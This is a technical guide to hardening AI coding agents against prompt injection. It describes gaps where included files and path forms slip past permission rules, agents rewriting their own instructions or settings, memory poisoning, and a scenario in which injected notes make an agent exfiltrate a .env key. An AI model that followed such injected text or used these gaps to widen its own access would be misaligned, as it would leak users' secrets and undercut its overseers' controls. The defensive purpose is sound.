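The harness reads included files itself, so a restriction on the model's tools may not apply to an include. In Claude Code, the sandbox covers only shell commands. The permission rules cover the built-in file tools and some shell commands, but not programs that open files on their own. The table shows whether each control would prevent a private file from being read. The last column assumes that the container holds the whole agent but not the private file.

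| What reads the file | Permission rule against reading it | Command sandbox that blocks it | Container without the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's Read tool | blocked | not blocked | blocked |
| a shell command such as cat that names the file | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| a Python script that opens the file | not blocked | blocked | blocked |
| a hook or local tool server | not blocked | not blocked | blocked |
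| an include directive in CLAUDE.md | not documented | not blocked | blocked |

A permission rule is a better starting point than a sandbox entry, because Claude Code adds rules against reading a file to the sandbox's list, while a sandbox entry has no effect on the Read tool. If the sandbox is on, one rule for .env therefore covers the first three rows. The University of Vermont recommends centrally managed rules for paths Claude should never touch, since users can't override them. A .claudeignore file has no effect.

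Anthropic says Claude Code's rules that deny access to files also cover files that users mention with @ in a prompt, files that Claude Code rereads after a change, and text that a connected editor shares. It doesn't mention files included through @ lines in CLAUDE.md. A user can test whether the rules cover those too by denying access to a dummy file, including it in CLAUDE.md, and asking Claude, with its tools turned off, for a word that appears only in that file.

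Cowork has the clearest documented limit on the harness's own reads. Its desktop sessions skip includes in the user's personal files if they point outside the working directory. In Gemini CLI's 2025 code, the ignore file doesn't apply to includes. In Codex, the model has to open a referenced file with a tool, so the agent's file permissions should apply.

A narrower version of the gap exists between two tools of the same agent. Docker resolves links and ../ before its file tools check .agentsignore, but the permission rules it derives from that list match against the path as the model wrote it. A rule for secrets.env can therefore miss ./secrets.env.

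Running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine is the most reliable approach, because the same limits then apply to the harness, its hooks and its tools. If the container has no access to the user's home directory, no include can load a private file from there. The line that loads ~/team/review.md would also fail, so the user would have to add a read-only copy of the checklist to the container.

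### Why the agent shouldn't edit its own instructions

A sandbox usually limits one session, but the agent may change files that the next session starts from. If the agent can edit CLAUDE.md, a sentence from a web page can become a standing instruction. If it can edit its settings, it may be able to give itself more permissions or add a hook that runs outside the sandbox. Li and colleagues examined twelve harnesses in their autonomous modes and found that ten let the agent change its own configuration without asking, while only Claude Code and Aider required approval.

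Claude Code's sandbox blocks commands from writing to the project's settings, skills, custom commands and hooks. OpenAI says Codex makes .git and .agents read-only inside folders the agent can otherwise write to. But a CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md at the top of a project isn't on Anthropic's list of protected paths for the sandbox or its list for permissions. Files included by a CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md aren't protected either, unless they are in a protected folder.

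In Claude Code, a rule against editing a file applies to the built-in editing tools and, when the sandbox is on, to shell commands. For the charts project, these rules in .claude/settings.json would cover the whole include tree and the .env file:

```
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": [
      "Edit(/CLAUDE.md)",
      "Edit(/AGENTS.md)",
      "Edit(/docs/style.md)",
      "Edit(/vendor/charts/NOTES.md)",
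      "Edit(~/team/review.md)",
      "Read(./.env)"
    ]
  }
}
```

On Linux, naming each file as above is safer because most wildcards in editing rules don't work for sandboxed commands. But Git can't replace a write-protected file from inside the sandbox, so the user has to download colleagues' changes to these files in a separate terminal. An agent that normally keeps CLAUDE.md up to date would have to suggest the new text in its reply and leave the edit to the user.

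Memory is harder to lock because the agent is supposed to write to it. Claude Code keeps a project's notes in the user's home directory by default, and Anthropic exempts these Markdown files from the extra check on protected paths. A misled agent could therefore save a false note that loads in later sessions, even if the user deletes the project and downloads a clean copy. A container doesn't prevent this if it shares the user's memory folder. For work on unfamiliar code, users can turn memory off with the `autoMemoryEnabled` setting, or discard the container and its memory afterwards.

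### One request under different limits

Suppose the notes from the charts publisher contain an instruction to send the access key in the project's .env file to an outside server, and the model follows it. Suppose also that each limit in the table applies to the whole agent, including its web tools, and is the only limit in place.

| Limits | Can the agent read the key? | Does the key reach the server? | What else could the notes achieve? |
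|---|---|---|---|
| none | yes | yes | changes to any of the user's files |
| writes only inside the project | yes | yes | changes to the project's code |
| network access only to listed hosts | yes | not directly, but perhaps through a listed site or a later program | changes to any of the user's files |
| secrets removed | no | no | theft of source code and changes to any of the user's files |

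Write limits don't protect the key, because the agent can send a file without changing any files. Network limits stop the agent from sending the key directly, but it could still put the key in the project's code, where it would become public with the next upload. Of these measures, only removing the key fully protects it, even if the model follows every instruction in the notes.

But an agent without the key can't test code that needs the real service. A test key that can access only fake data usually solves this, and anyone who steals it gains very little.

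With all three limits in place, the notes could mainly affect the project's source code, which the user can check before accepting any changes.

### Automated review of outside contributions

An agent that reviews pull requests has to read text from strangers, so the workflow should give it very little to misuse. The arrangement below keeps the contributor's text out of the instructions and leaves the decision to a person:

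```
REVIEW(pull request):
    load the main branch in a new container
    add the pull request as a plain text file of changes
    start the agent with:
        instructions and settings from the main branch
        no project secrets
        a token that can only read the repository
        network access only to the model's provider
    save the agent's answer as text
    stop the agent and delete the container
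    have a separate program post the answer as a comment
    wait for a maintainer to decide whether to merge
```

Loading the main branch affects the system prompt as well as which CLAUDE.md the agent reads. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code 2.1.88 put the last five commit messages in the system prompt at launch. If the workflow had switched to the contributor's branch, some of those messages would have been the contributor's, with more authority than the maintainers' instruction file. Providing the changes as a text file also avoids a full copy of the contributor's branch, which could contain instruction files that load when the agent opens a nearby file.

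Claude Code has launch options for repositories that the user didn't write, but each covers only part of the risk. According to Anthropic, `--setting-sources user` makes Claude Code ignore the project's settings files and tool servers. `--bare` turns off the project's hooks, skills and tool servers, but environment variables and some helper commands in the project's settings still apply. These options are worth adding, but they don't replace a clean copy of the main branch.

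The harness needs one secret, the key for the model's service, and the workflow should keep it from any commands the agent runs. In Claude Code, setting `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB` strips credentials from the environment of the programs it starts. Using a separate key with a low spending limit would further reduce the damage if the key leaked.

The program that posts the comment needs permission to write comments, but it doesn't use a model that could be misled. It should still treat the agent's answer as untrusted, because some projects have bots that deploy or merge code when a comment contains a certain command. The program should put the answer in a quotation or code block, and the bots should ignore comments from the program's account. The agent's approval also shouldn't count towards the reviews required for a merge.

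The maintainers can run the contributor's tests in another container without secrets. These measures don't ensure a good review, because a contributor may still persuade the agent to overlook a flaw, as happened in the staged Codex case. A maintainer therefore has to read the code even when the agent approves it.

### Tracking where data came from

A sandbox applies the same limits to everything an agent does, so it can't permit an email that the user requested while blocking an identical one prompted by a hostile web page. Some newer designs label each piece of data with its origin and use the labels to decide which actions are safe.

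*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, CaMeL. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values such as a date or an address. An ordinary interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call. Because the first model never reads the untrusted text, hostile instructions there can't add a step to the program, though they can still cause a wrong value to be extracted.

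The labels can follow simple rules. As in Biba's model, a value made from two others gets the lower of their trust levels. A second label covers secrecy. Suppose R(x) is the set of people who may see a value x. If the agent combines x and y into a new value z, then

R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

The system permits sending z to a recipient only if that recipient is in R(z), the set of permitted readers of z. In the charts project, only the user may see the key in .env, while anyone may see the public source code. A message that contains both is restricted to the key's readers, so the system would refuse to send it to the publisher's server.

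CaMeL completed 77% of the AgentDojo benchmark tasks with its security guarantees, while the same kind of agent without them completed 84%. The guarantees cover the program's steps and the flow of data, but not whether the information the second model extracts is true. If a web page gives a false date, CaMeL may put that date in the user's calendar.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that lets the main model keep planning as it works. FIDES stores untrusted tool results in variables, which the model can pass to tools without reading them. If the model does read one, the trust level of its context falls, and the policy can block risky actions from then on. This is close to Biba's low-water mark policy, but hiding text in variables delays the fall in trust, so more tasks can finish.

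These designs are harder to use when the agent can't plan far ahead. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model writes all the steps, with alternatives for different situations, before the agent sees the screen. The resulting agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on the OSWorld benchmark. An attacker could still steer them into a harmful choice among the plan's alternatives.

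Included files pose a more basic problem because their authors want them to influence the plan. If the planning model reads the charts publisher's notes, the system has treated them as trusted. If only the second model reads them, their instructions can't guide the work. AgentDojo includes a small version of this problem, a task in which the user asks the agent to follow all the instructions in an email. CaMeL can't complete such a task securely because the steps come from untrusted text.

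Part of the guidance could still get through as a choice from a fixed list. The planning model could query which version of the chart functions to use and accept only 2 or 3. A choice among k options carries at most log₂ k bits, so the publisher would control a single bit. The maintainers would have to make sure both answers were safe. This works for version numbers and perhaps for indentation, but nobody could reduce a whole style guide to such choices.

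The rule about who may see a value is easier to adopt, because a harness can stop the key in .env from leaving the computer without deciding whether the notes are advice or an attack. But once the model has read the key, anything it writes could contain the key, so a strict system would have to keep all its later output private, including ordinary code. The harness should therefore refuse to include .env.
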